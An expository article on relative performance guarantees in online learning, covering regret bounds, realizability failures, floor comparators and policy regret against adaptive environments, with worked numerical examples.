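# What relative performance guarantees promise a learner weaker than its environment

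## Learners, reference classes and what it is to be outmatched

In learning theory, a relative performance guarantee is a proven limit on how much worse a learner does than the best member of a chosen set of alternatives. The alternatives may be forecasters whose advice the learner hears, actions it could have repeated every time, traders who bet against its prices, or hypotheses in a Bayesian prior. Such guarantees need few assumptions about the world, and some need none. But if every alternative does badly, a learner can satisfy the guarantee and still do badly. This matters most when the environment far outmatches both the learner and every alternative in the set.

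### Rounds, losses and regret

The basic setting is a repeated game. In each round the learner makes a prediction or picks an action, the environment produces an outcome, and the learner incurs a loss, a number that measures how bad the choice was. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) starts with a guessing game in which an opponent secretly picks a number $y_t$ between 0 and 1, and the player guesses $x_t$ and incurs a loss of $(x_t - y_t)^2$.

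To say what counts as playing well, suppose first that the opponent draws the numbers independently from one fixed distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. A player who knew the distribution would guess its mean every time and would still expect to pay $\sigma^2 T$ over $T$ rounds. Nobody can expect to pay less, so it makes sense to score a player by the excess over that amount. Orabona then drops the assumption about the distribution and keeps the score. The baseline becomes the cost of the best single guess in hindsight, and the excess over it is the regret. Write $C_{\text{player}}$ for the total that the player pays over the $T$ rounds, and $C(x)$ for the total that the same guess $x$ in every round would have cost. Then

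$$\text{Regret}_T \;=\; C_{\text{player}} \;-\; \min_{0\le x\le 1} C(x)$$

A player who always guesses the average of the numbers so far has regret of at most $4 + 4\ln T$ after $T$ rounds. This holds on every sequence, including one the opponent designs to hurt the player. Over 1,000 rounds the limit is about 32, or 0.03 a round.

Dropping the assumption changed what the baseline means, however. The amount $\sigma^2 T$ was the lowest expected loss any player could achieve, whereas the new baseline is only the lowest loss a *fixed guess* can achieve. If the opponent alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, the best fixed guess is one half, which gives a total loss of 250 over 1,000 rounds, while a player who spots the pattern has almost no loss. Orabona concedes that a single fixed guess is no longer the obvious competitor on arbitrary sequences, but keeps it because it is simple and still useful.

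The general version replaces fixed guesses with any set of experts, policies, traders or hypotheses. This set is the reference class, and each member of it is a comparator. Write $L_T$ for the learner's total loss and $L_T(c)$ for the loss of comparator $c$ on the same rounds. Then

$$L_T \;=\; \min_{c} L_T(c) \;+\; \text{Regret}_T$$

This is true by definition. A relative guarantee bounds only the second term, the regret, whereas an absolute guarantee bounds $L_T$ itself, without reference to a comparator. Statisticians have long made a similar split. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes regret as the online counterpart of estimation error, the gap between a predictor and the comparators in its class. The shortfall of the best comparator itself is usually called approximation error.

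The two terms can differ greatly in size, as a result in *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice* (Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, 1994) shows. The learner hears $N$ experts before each prediction. For squared loss, an algorithm due to Vladimir Vovk never loses more than $\tfrac12 \ln N$ beyond the best expert, however long the game lasts. With 1,000 experts that is about 3.5. If the best expert loses 100 over 10,000 rounds, the learner loses at most about 103.5, which is excellent. If the best expert loses 8,000, the limit is about 8,003.5. The guarantee holds in both cases, and Haussler and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is allowed "a large loss if none of the experts is good".

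*Robust Online Learning* (2026) restates, in an appendix, the standard bound for losses between 0 and 1, in which regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T\log N}$. It stresses that the bound holds for any set of experts, so they could all be useless. The appendix also gives a sharper bound. If the best expert loses at most $L^*$, the learner's expected loss is at most $L^*$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{L^*\log N}+\log N$. With a poor reference class, both $L^*$ and the permitted regret are larger, though the regret grows more slowly than $L^*$.

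### Realizability and why it fails

A standard way to bound the first term is to assume that the reference class contains the truth. Suppose that one of 1,000 experts predicting yes or no never errs, and the learner doesn't know which. The learner can follow the majority of the experts that have not yet made a mistake. Each time it errs, at least half of those experts have erred too and drop out, so it makes at most nine mistakes. This guarantee is absolute, but it depends entirely on the assumption that one expert is perfect. Without that assumption, every expert may eventually drop out, and the limit of nine no longer holds.

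For a Bayesian learner the corresponding assumption is realizability: the true environment is in the hypothesis class, with some positive probability in the prior. Game theorists call a related condition a grain of truth. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of its own environment, point out that Bayesian learning keeps some value even when realizability fails. The argument takes two lines. A learner with prior $\pi$ predicts with a weighted mixture of its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to a body of evidence $e$ is at least $\pi(h)\,h(e)$ for every hypothesis $h$. Score predictions by log loss, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and this becomes

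$$-\log P(e)\;\le\;-\log h(e)\;+\;\log\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

(The survey prints the last term as $\log \pi(h)$, which is negative; the sign should be reversed.) With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses and logarithms to base 2, the learner is never more than about 10 bits behind any of them. If one hypothesis is true, no predictor can expect to beat it, so the learner is within 10 bits of the best that anyone could expect. If none is true, the learner is still within 10 bits of the best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may itself be far from the truth. Demski and Garrabrant call this property relative bounded loss and warn that it leaves out much that one would want from beliefs, such as calibration.

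Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain why we should expect realizability to fail. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and he can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might have been. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. A complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would take up all of her and leave no room for anything else. So the exact truth isn't among her hypotheses, and learning more won't add it.

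Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, give the size argument a formal setting. They use Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that all update by the same rule, each according to its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so it can also simulate an agent, which is then a finite patch of cells. They prove that the size of the patch limits the agent's capacity, so there are patterns of input and output it can't produce. A bigger patch makes a more capable agent, but its capacity is still limited. The theorem is about what such an agent can do, not what has positive probability in its prior, but it supports the size argument.

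Unlimited computing power doesn't automatically help either. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself can't be computed even in this generous sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI therefore lies outside the first one's class, so any analysis that assumes realizability no longer applies. A reflective oracle can fix this. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about machines which themselves consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would produce a paradox. Agents equipped with one can have a grain of truth about each other, meaning that each gives some probability to the other's actual behaviour, but Demski and Garrabrant note that they still need unlimited processing power.

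Complexity alone doesn't make a truth unlearnable. With only two hypotheses to choose between, a few easy test cases may show which is true, however hard each is to work out in full. But this assumes that somebody has already put the exact truth on the list. Nobody can do that for the real universe, and a designer who could would hardly need a learner. In practice the class has to be broad and fairly uninformative, and such a class is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the world.

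### Three ways of being outmatched

A learner is outmatched when its environment is beyond what it can represent, compute or anticipate. These are three different problems, and a small example of each shows the difference.

**Representation.** Here the truth is not in the learner's class. Suppose a learner assumes that a coin has some fixed unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand and every flip independent, but the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. Over 1,000 flips the best comparator in the class is the fair coin, which loses 1,000 bits. The learner loses about 1,004.7, so its regret is under five bits, yet a predictor that used the previous flip would have lost almost nothing. The learner's estimate does at least settle near one half, which is harmless. If the runs instead double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), then at the end of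 each long run the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not appear at all in the next run, and its estimate swings back and forth forever. Both coins follow very simple rules. The learner is outmatched because its class omits those rules, whatever the size of the environment.

**Computation.** The truth may take more computation than any comparator has. Suppose an environment runs a short program and reveals, in round $t$, the bit that the program has computed after $2^t$ steps. The learner has the program's full text, but it and all its comparators may run only $t^2$ steps in round $t$, and the program has no shortcut. By round 60 the answer takes more than $10^{18}$ steps to compute, and the budget is 3,600. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem on a larger scale, where an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions of its universe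 and still be able to infer the consequences only very roughly. They call the resulting doubt logical uncertainty. Whether realizability holds here depends on what "containing the truth" means. The learner has the right hypothesis in writing but can't work out what it predicts, and so can't tell how much credit to give it when an observation comes in.

In the **strategy** case, the environment predicts the learner and acts on the prediction. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of the same chapter of the survey, gives the example of someone who must map the final route of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong. Any definite map will be false, however clever the mapmaker. Lugosi's lecture slides, *online learning with structured experts*, give a numerical counterpart with two actions. In every round the environment assigns a loss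 of 1 to the action the learner picks and 0 to the other. After $n$ rounds the learner has lost $n$. The two actions' losses also add up to $n$, so one of them has lost at most $n/2$, and the learner's regret is at least $n/2$. A relative guarantee could hold in the other two cases but be worth little, whereas here none holds, at least for a learner whose choice the environment can foresee. This leaves aside the effect of randomising.

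A learner inside a larger world may well face all of these troubles, but it can also face some without the others, and the size of the world is a poor guide to which. The atmosphere is immensely more complicated than any forecaster, yet tomorrow's rain doesn't depend on the forecast. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) study a simple agent in a vast environment, such as the World Wide Web, which an agent meets through keystrokes and pixels. Their agent carries only a coarse summary of its past, and they bound its regret against a reference class of policies. The time it needs to approach its long-run performance depends on the complexity of that summary and on how long it takes to evaluate the best policy the agent can represent, but not on the complexity of the environment. Because the summary is coarse, the agent also suffers a lasting loss per step, in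 proportion to how badly the summary distorts the value of its actions.

A simple environment can still outmatch a more complex learner. Lugosi's environment fits in one line of code. In 1953 Claude Shannon described a machine that played matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The machine was built from relays at Bell Labs as a simpler version of one by D. W. Hagelbarger. According to LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, it used a model with just eight states to predict its human opponents, relying on the fact that people are bad at behaving randomly. The machine was the human player's environment, and although it was far simpler than the player, it was built to exploit whatever pattern the player fell into.

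One view is that relative guarantees are the only meaningful kind for a learner in a world larger than itself. The opposing view is that they become empty once the environment outmatches the learner and every comparator in its class.

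## What a regret bound promises when every expert predicts badly

A relative guarantee can still be useful when the reference class is weak, but how useful depends on how much regret it allows and how long the game lasts. The two best-known regret bounds and a few worked examples show when a weak class is useful.

### Two bounds and where they come from

The mixture bound guarantees that a Bayesian mixture's total log loss exceeds each expert's by at most minus the log of that expert's prior weight. It covers round-by-round prediction because of how the mixture updates. After each outcome, the mixture multiplies every expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. When the mixture's probabilities for all $T$ outcomes are multiplied together, the rescaling cancels, leaving the sum of the experts' probabilities for the whole sequence,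 each multiplied by its prior weight. This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, which gives the bound. The bound therefore doesn't grow with $T$, and it holds even for an infinite class of experts. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, suggests giving the $k$-th expert on an endless list a weight of $1/(k(k+1))$. These weights sum to 1, and the learner never trails the thousandth expert by more than about 20 bits.

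When many hypotheses make nearly the same predictions, a regret bound can use their combined prior weight instead of the weight of a single one. In *The Universality Lens*, Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) group all the hypotheses whose predictions diverge from the truth by at most $\varepsilon^2$ per round. The expected excess loss per round is then at most $\varepsilon^2 + \frac1T\log\frac1w$, where $w$ is the group's total prior weight. They assume that the truth is in the class, so $\varepsilon$ can shrink as $T$ grows. The same steps work without that assumption, but $\varepsilon^2$ then can't fall below the divergence between the truth and the nearest hypothesis. A learner weaker than its environment may therefore keep incurring that much excess loss in every round, however large $T$ becomes.

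When the loss is a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the standard method is Hedge, also called exponential weights. Before each round, Hedge gives expert $i$ the weight $e^{-\eta L(i)}$, where $L(i)$ is the expert's total loss so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate that sets how sharply an expert's weight falls as its loss grows. Hedge then picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it.

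To bound Hedge's loss, follow the sum of the $N$ weights, $W$. It starts at $N$. In each round it shrinks by a factor equal to the average of $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss of an expert drawn as the learner draws it. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, limits this factor to $e^{-\eta m+\eta^2/8}$, where $m$ is the learner's expected loss in the round. After $T$ rounds, therefore,

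$$W\;\le\;N\,e^{-\eta L_T+\eta^2T/8}$$

But $W$ is also at least the weight of any single expert $c$, which is $e^{-\eta L_T(c)}$. Put the two together, take logarithms and divide by $\eta$:

$$L_T\;\le\;L_T(c)\;+\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}\;+\;\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The term with $\ln N$ is the price of not knowing at the start which expert is best, and a slow learner pays it for longer. The last term is the price of reacting to noise. They are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, and the bound becomes

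$$L_T\;\le\;\min_c L_T(c)\;+\;\sqrt{\tfrac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

Koolen, in *The Pareto Regret Frontier*, quotes the bound in this form. (Here $L_T(c)$ is what expert $c$ loses on the rounds as they happened. Policy regret, which asks what would have happened had the learner followed $c$ from the start, is a different quantity.)

### A thousand experts, the best of them wrong 49% of the time

Suppose 1,000 experts predict a series of yes-or-no outcomes, and the best of them is wrong 49% of the time. Coin-flip guesses would be wrong half the time on average. Hedge's bound gives the following limits on expected errors.

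| Rounds | Best expert's errors | Regret allowed | Limit for the learner | Coin-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,900 | 186 | 5,086 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 49,000 | 588 | 49,588 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 490,000 | 1,858 | 491,858 | 500,000 |

At 10,000 rounds the guarantee tells us nothing, since coin-flipping would do better than the limit. At a million rounds the same thousand experts give a limit more than 8,000 errors below coin-flipping. The best expert's lead over a coin grows in proportion to $T$, while the allowed regret grows only with $\sqrt T$, so the lead wins in the end. If the best expert is right a fraction $\tfrac12+\gamma$ of the time, the crossover comes at

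$$T\;=\;\frac{\ln N}{2\gamma^2}$$

which here is about 34,500 rounds. Squaring the number of experts, to a million, only doubles the wait. Cutting the lead from one percentage point to a tenth of a point multiplies it by 100, to about 3.5 million rounds.

The wait comes from the difficulty of telling skill from luck among many experts, not from a defect in Hedge. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares choosing a prediction rule to choosing an archer for a competition after each has taken one trial shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably get lucky and be chosen over a good one. Likewise, if all 1,000 experts were flipping coins, the luckiest would make only about 4,840 errors in 10,000 rounds, so a record of 4,900 is no sign of skill. Over a million rounds, the luckiest would make about 498,400, so a record of 490,000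 is far too low to be luck.

The regret bound $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ is also, for large $N$, roughly how many fewer errors the luckiest of $N$ experts makes than the average one when they all guess random bits by flipping coins. Every learner expects $T/2$ errors on those bits, the same as the average expert, so no algorithm can guarantee much less regret.

The wait is as long under log loss as with Hedge, even though the regret bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds. An expert that gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.51 and is right 51% of the time loses about 0.00029 bits less per round than a fair coin. Singling out that expert from 1,000 adds about 10 bits to the learner's loss, which the expert's advantage over the coin offsets after about 34,500 rounds.

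The sharper bound, of order $\sqrt{L^*\log N}$, makes little difference in this example. AdaHedge, a variant of Hedge described in *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025), achieves roughly that regret, but when the best expert's loss $L^*$ is $0.49\,T$, replacing $T$ with $L^*$ only about halves the quantity under the root.

A longer horizon doesn't make the experts more accurate, either. As $T$ grows, the upper bound on the learner's error rate approaches 49% but never falls below it. If the outcomes follow a rule that no expert uses, a predictor that used it might make no errors, but the bound would still allow the learner to be wrong about 49% of the time.

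### A coin whose runs keep doubling

We assumed the 49% in that example, but we can compute how weak the class of fixed biases is for the coin whose runs double in length (one head, two tails, four heads and so on). After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the learner that began with every bias equally likely gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession.

There is a continuum of possible biases, so each one has a prior weight of zero and the mixture bound doesn't apply directly. A short calculation gives a bound anyway. The mixture gives any particular sequence with $k$ heads in $T$ flips a probability of

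$$\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}$$

The best fixed bias in hindsight is $k/T$. Let $p^*$ be the probability it gives to the sequence. Then $\binom{T}{k}\,p^*$ is the probability that a coin with this bias produces exactly $k$ heads, so it can't exceed 1. The mixture's probability is therefore at least $p^*/(T+1)$, and its regret is at most $\log_2(T+1)$ bits.

After ten complete runs, the coin has been flipped 1,023 times, giving 341 heads and 682 tails. The best fixed bias is therefore two thirds tails, which loses about 0.92 bits a flip, or 939 bits in total. The learner loses about 944 bits, so its regret is under five bits, within the bound of ten. Its loss is also 8% lower than the 1,023 bits it would have lost by giving heads and tails equal probability on every flip.

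Stopping at a different point doesn't help. The best fixed bias has an average loss of about 0.92 bits per flip at the end of every run after the first, and more in between, rising to a full bit whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal. The learner does worst just after a run ends, when its estimate still favours the wrong side. It loses nearly 1.6 bits on each of the next flips, whereas predicting a fair coin would lose one.

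Far better predictors exist outside the class. The rule "the next flip will match the last one" makes only nine mistakes in the 1,022 flips after the first, while a learner that bets on the side Laplace's rule favours is wrong on about a third of them. A hypothesis that specifies the doubling pattern exactly has zero loss. If the learner had included it with a prior weight of 1/1,000, the mixture bound would have limited its total loss to about 10 bits. Omitting it adds more than 900 bits to the learner's loss, compared with the five bits of regret that the bound covers.

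### What bounded loss leaves open

Demski and Garrabrant, in the web version of their survey published by MIRI, list five things that can go wrong for a Bayesian learner when the truth is outside its hypothesis class, even though its loss relative to each hypothesis stays bounded. Three of them occur in the doubling coin example.

The learner's beliefs may never settle, as its endlessly swinging estimate shows. Its probabilities may not be calibrated either. When a calibrated forecaster often gives heads a probability of about one half, heads should come up in about half of those rounds. The estimate from Laplace's rule passes through one half once in every run, rising during runs of heads and falling during runs of tails, and each time it stays near one half for twice as many flips as the time before. The flips with forecasts near one half therefore form doubling runs too, and the share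 of heads among them keeps swinging between one third and two thirds.

The learner's estimates of hidden quantities may be bad. In this model it estimates the coin's bias, which doesn't exist. Yet after 1,023 flips it is confident that the probability of tails is two thirds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. One run later it is just as confident that the probability is one third, more than 20 of those standard deviations away.

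Estimates of averages may also be arbitrarily wrong. Log loss depends on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are worth. Suppose an event worth a million dollars happens once in 1,000 rounds, and every hypothesis in the class puts its probability at one in 100,000. The learner will value a round at \$10 when it is worth \$1,000 on average. This mistake adds only about 0.005 bits a round to its expected log loss.

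Finally, the learner may get causes wrong. A falling barometer and a coming storm share a cause in the atmosphere. If no hypothesis in the class includes that cause, the best predictor may be one that treats the falling barometer as the cause of the storm. It will forecast well, but acting on it will not prevent a storm.

The gap between forecasting and acting affects even AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. Its predictions have bounded loss relative to any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable. But according to MIRI's page, the existing optimality results for its actions all assume realizability.

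### A floor comparator and its price

A relative guarantee can yield an absolute one if the reference class includes a comparator whose performance is known in advance. Coin-flipping is one such comparator, with $T/2$ expected errors in any environment that can't foresee the coin. No forecaster can guarantee fewer expected errors on arbitrary bits, because for any forecaster some sequence goes against its forecast in every round. Adding coin-flipping to the 1,000 experts gives Hedge a weak absolute guarantee of at most about 5,186 expected errors in 10,000 rounds, even if every other expert is always wrong.

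Under log loss, a learner that gives half of its prior weight to the fair coin never loses more than $T+1$ bits over $T$ rounds. This raises its regret bound against every other hypothesis by only one bit.

The learner gives up more when losses are bounded, because standard algorithms can fall well below the floor. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with two experts, one earning 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the other 0, 1, 0, 1. Each expert ends with $T/2$, as does a learner that always splits its weight evenly. Hedge does worse because it shifts some weight towards the first expert each time that expert earns a point, and the second expert earns in the next round. Over 10,000 rounds, with the learning rate derived above, Hedge ends about 29 points short of the 5,000 that each expert earns.

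Even-Dar and colleagues prove a trade-off between regret to the best expert and regret to the average of the experts. It applies to every algorithm, including Hedge, whose weights on two experts depend only on how far one is ahead of the other. Suppose that one expert keeps winning and the algorithm takes $\rho$ rounds to raise its weight on that expert from one half to two thirds. During those rounds, the algorithm loses at least $\rho/3$ more than the winner. In at least one of them, the weight must rise by at least $1/(6\rho)$. An opponent can then make the two experts alternate around that point, so that the algorithm falls behind the average by at least $1/(6\rho)$ in every pair of rounds, or by order $T/\rho$ over $T$ rounds. The product of the two regrets is therefore at least of order $T$. If such an algorithm trails the average by only a constant, it may trail the best expert by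 an amount proportional to $T$, which makes its guarantee against the best expert useless.

Other algorithms can avoid this limit. Even-Dar and colleagues construct one, Phased Aggression, that starts with almost all its weight on the floor and the rest on an ordinary algorithm with regret $R$. Whenever the best expert is ahead of the floor by $2R$, it starts a new phase and restarts the ordinary algorithm with double the weight. It gains a lead over the floor in each completed phase, and these leads offset almost everything it can lose in the current phase. The algorithm never ends more than one point below the floor, and its regret against the best expert is at most $2R(\log_2 R+1)$.

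In the 49% example, the ordinary algorithm can be Hedge and the floor an even split between "always yes" and "always no". Over a million rounds, $R$ is about 1,858 and the limit on regret to the best expert is about 44,000. The best expert makes only 10,000 fewer errors than coin-flipping, so that limit is too loose to help yet. The learner's best guarantee is at most 500,001 expected errors. The crossover moves from about 34,500 rounds to about 28 million.

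Later work shows that most of this price was unnecessary. Kapralov and Panigrahy (2010), in *Prediction strategies without loss*, study a gambler who predicts bits, wins a point for each correct prediction and loses one for each wrong prediction. The gambler can also bet any fraction of a point. Here the floor comparator is never betting, which earns exactly zero. No gambler can be sure of never losing except by staying out. On random bits every strategy has an expected payoff of zero, so a strategy that wins on some sequences must lose on others. But the losses can be tiny. For any $\varepsilon\ge 1/\sqrt T$, their algorithm has regret of at most $14\varepsilon T$ to the better of "always 0" and "always 1", and its expected loss is at most

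$$2\sqrt T\,e^{-\varepsilon^2T}$$

Over a million rounds, $\varepsilon=0.003$ limits regret to 42,000 points and losses to a quarter of a point. If 55% of the bits are ones, always betting on 1 earns 100,000 points, so the algorithm's expected gain is at least about 58,000. If 51% are ones, always betting on 1 earns 20,000, which is less than the permitted regret, so the only guarantee is that the gambler won't lose more than a quarter of a point.

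The algorithm keeps a running tally of the bits, giving older bits gradually less weight. It bets almost nothing while the tally is near zero and a full point once the tally is large, so it loses almost nothing on an alternating sequence. Kapralov and Panigrahy also extend the method to $N$ experts and any floor chosen in advance, and prove that no algorithm can improve on the trade-off by more than constant factors. The result directly answers Even-Dar and colleagues' question, since the gambler's game is the two-expert game on a different scale. *A Differential Equations Approach to Optimizing Regret Trade-offs* (2013) converts a regret of $R$ and a loss of $L$ for the gambler into regrets of $R/2$ to the best expert and $L/2$ to the average.

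Koolen works out the exact trade-off for two comparators. A learner that must never fall even slightly behind one of them has to copy it in every round, and may then trail the other by as much as $T$ errors. Allowing a small regret to the first comparator removes most of that possible regret to the second. Over a million rounds, a learner that treats both comparators alike can hold its regret to each at about 400 errors. By his formula, it can instead hold its regret to the floor below half an error if it accepts a regret of up to about 3,000 to the other comparator. The floor makes 500,000 errors, so this learner is guaranteed to make almost no more than that. If the other comparator is a single expert that is wrong 49% of the time, the learner's limit falls to about 493,000.

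The main drawback of a floor is delay. The learner needs stronger evidence before it departs from the floor, and until then it benefits little from a weak class. The absolute guarantee it gets in exchange is also no better than the floor itself. Doing no worse than a coin is of little use to a forecaster, but never losing more than a quarter of a point can be very valuable to a gambler whose opponent knows more.

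### When no mixture of the experts will do

So far the best comparator has been weak, but the learner could at least keep up with it. Ryabko shows that a Bayesian mixture cannot always do this. For some reference classes, every mixture over the class has linear regret, meaning that it trails some expert by an amount proportional to $T$. Yet a simple predictor outside the class has regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against every expert.

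Suppose a coin shows 1 a third of the time, so that predicting its flips with the right probabilities gives an average loss of 0.92 bits per flip. The example has one expert for each infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s converges to one third at the rate typical of such a coin. Each expert predicts with the coin's probabilities as long as the data match its sequence. After the first mismatch, it predicts a third symbol, 2, with certainty from then on.

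Suppose the data are one of these sequences. After 1,000 rounds the matching expert has lost about 918 bits. Every expert whose sequence began differently has given the data a probability of zero, so only experts whose sequences share the first 1,000 symbols still contribute to the mixture. The prior is spread over about $2^{918}$ typical beginnings, so a typical beginning can have a prior weight of no more than about $2^{-918}$. The mixture therefore loses about 918 bits because of its prior, in addition to the 918 bits that the matching expert loses. Its total loss is about 1,837 bits, whereas assigning equal probability to the three symbols would lose only 1,585.

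The one-third coin, which isn't in the class, loses about 918 bits on the same data. Ryabko averages it with two other simple predictors that handle the remaining cases. On any data, the resulting predictor loses at most as much as any expert plus an amount that becomes negligible per round.

This doesn't contradict the mixture bound. The learner still trails by at most minus the log of the prior weight, but here the relevant weight shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. This is possible because the class is uncountable, and Ryabko notes that any class with this property must be. With a countable class, the regret to each expert is bounded by a constant. Any class that a computer can list is countable, so this exact failure can't happen to a learner whose experts a computer can list. But countability gives little protection over a fixed number of rounds, since a finite class of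 $2^{918}$ experts, one for each typical beginning, produces the same loss over 1,000 rounds.

The failure also depends on the experts being bad. Ryabko cites earlier results for data on which some expert's average error tends to zero. If any predictor succeeds on all such data, then some Bayesian mixture over the class does too. The failure arises only when the best expert keeps losing at a steady rate. Each expert in the example already gives the data too little probability, and a prior can only lower it further. A successful predictor would have to raise it, and Ryabko argues that other standard ways of combining experts fail here for the same reason. The class is contrived, since its experts give up forever after one surprise, but no general test is known for whether a given class has this problem, beyond special cases such as countable classes and certain parametric families.

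If the truth is in the class, some Bayesian mixture always achieves the best possible worst-case average loss, even when that loss is well above zero. In *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2016) therefore advises enlarging the class until it contains the truth, and accepting a larger guaranteed error, rather than minimising regret to a class that excludes it.

An outmatched learner's class can't contain an exact description of the world, but Ryabko doesn't require one. The modeller can treat whatever they can't explain as an arbitrary sequence, and he suggests a simple distribution over all such sequences, independent flips of a fair coin. In the simplest case, where the modeller can explain nothing, the enlarged class reduces to the same floor comparator as before.

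## Environments that react to the learner or plan around it

Forecasting a coin flip doesn't affect the coin, so an expert's record shows what the learner would have lost by following that expert. When the environment reacts to the learner, the record no longer shows this, because external regret compares the learner with every comparator on a history that the learner's own actions helped produce. A learner can do as well as all of them on that history and still do far worse than if it had followed one of them from the start.

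### Regret on a history the learner made

Suppose a learner chooses between actions A and B in each round, and only its first choice matters. It loses nothing in the first round. If it opens with A, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, and if it opens with B, it never loses anything. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that opens with A loses 999. Its external regret is zero because, after that opening, B would also have lost 1 in each later round, even though playing B from the start would have avoided the whole loss.

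Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, use this kind of environment in a proof and propose a measure that registers the mistake. They let the loss in round $t$ depend on everything the learner has done so far, and write it $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$. If $X_1,\dots,X_T$ are the learner's actions, which may be random, its external regret to the best constant action is

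$$\max_y\;\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right]$$

and its policy regret is

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right]-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

In the first formula, the environment responds to the learner's real actions, and the comparator's action $y$ replaces the learner's in one round at a time. Arora and colleagues point out that this describes a learner who "somehow manages to secretly play" a different action. In the second formula, the environment responds to $y$ from the beginning. The two regrets are equal if the environment ignores the learner's past actions. In the example, external regret is 0 and policy regret is 999.

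A learner can even lower its external regret by making every action do badly. Suppose that some action always makes the environment assign a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating this action does about as badly as possible, but so does every comparator on the same rounds, so the regret levels off at a constant.

### What makes policy regret controllable

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against every adaptive environment, even if the only comparators are constant actions. Any learner plays some action first with probability $p>0$. If the environment imposes the maximum loss in every later round when the learner opens with that action, and no loss otherwise, the learner's expected policy regret is about $pT$. Randomising over $k$ actions can't reduce this below about $T/k$, since at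 least one action must have an opening probability of $1/k$ or more. With two actions, the environment can therefore always force a policy regret of about $T/2$. Randomising does keep external regret sublinear against the environment in Lugosi's slides, which assigns a loss to whichever action it predicts, because Hedge's bound on expected loss requires only that the environment can't see the current random draw.

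One of the two members of the reference class would have had no losses here, but the learner has only one chance to pick it and no information to guide the choice. De Farias and Megiddo's *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* gives a version with a secret string. In repeated matching pennies, the opponent plays at random for the first $s$ rounds. If the player's choices in those rounds match the string, the opponent plays tails forever afterwards, which lets the player win every round from then on. Otherwise the opponent keeps playing at random. An expert that opens with the string will earn nearly a point a round, while everyone else averages zero. If $s$ is 20, a learner that doesn't know the string has about one chance in a million of playing it.

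These environments never forget. Arora and colleagues obtain a positive result when the loss depends only on the current action and the $m$ before it. A fee for switching actions fits this description with $m=1$. Their method takes an ordinary algorithm and makes it hold each chosen action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, then reports only the average loss of the batch back to it. After $m$ rounds of the same action, the environment has forgotten whatever came before, so it charges exactly what it would have charged a learner that had always played that action. Only the first $m$ rounds of each batch are misleading. If $R(J)$ bounds the ordinary algorithm's regret over $J$ decisions, the policy regret is at most

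$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

provided that $\tau$ exceeds $m$. Longer batches mislead less but leave fewer decisions to learn from. For EXP3, a relative of Hedge for learners that see only the loss of the action they chose, the best balance gives a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how useful this can be. Each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move, so $m=1$. Over a million rounds, always cooperating earns 3 million points and always defecting about 1 million. EXP3 in batches of 47 rounds has a policy regret of at most about 213,000 points, which guarantees an expected total of nearly 2.8 million. Over 1,000 rounds, however,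 the bound is about 2,100 points. Always cooperating earns only 1,996 points more than always defecting, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the learner will do even as well as always defecting.

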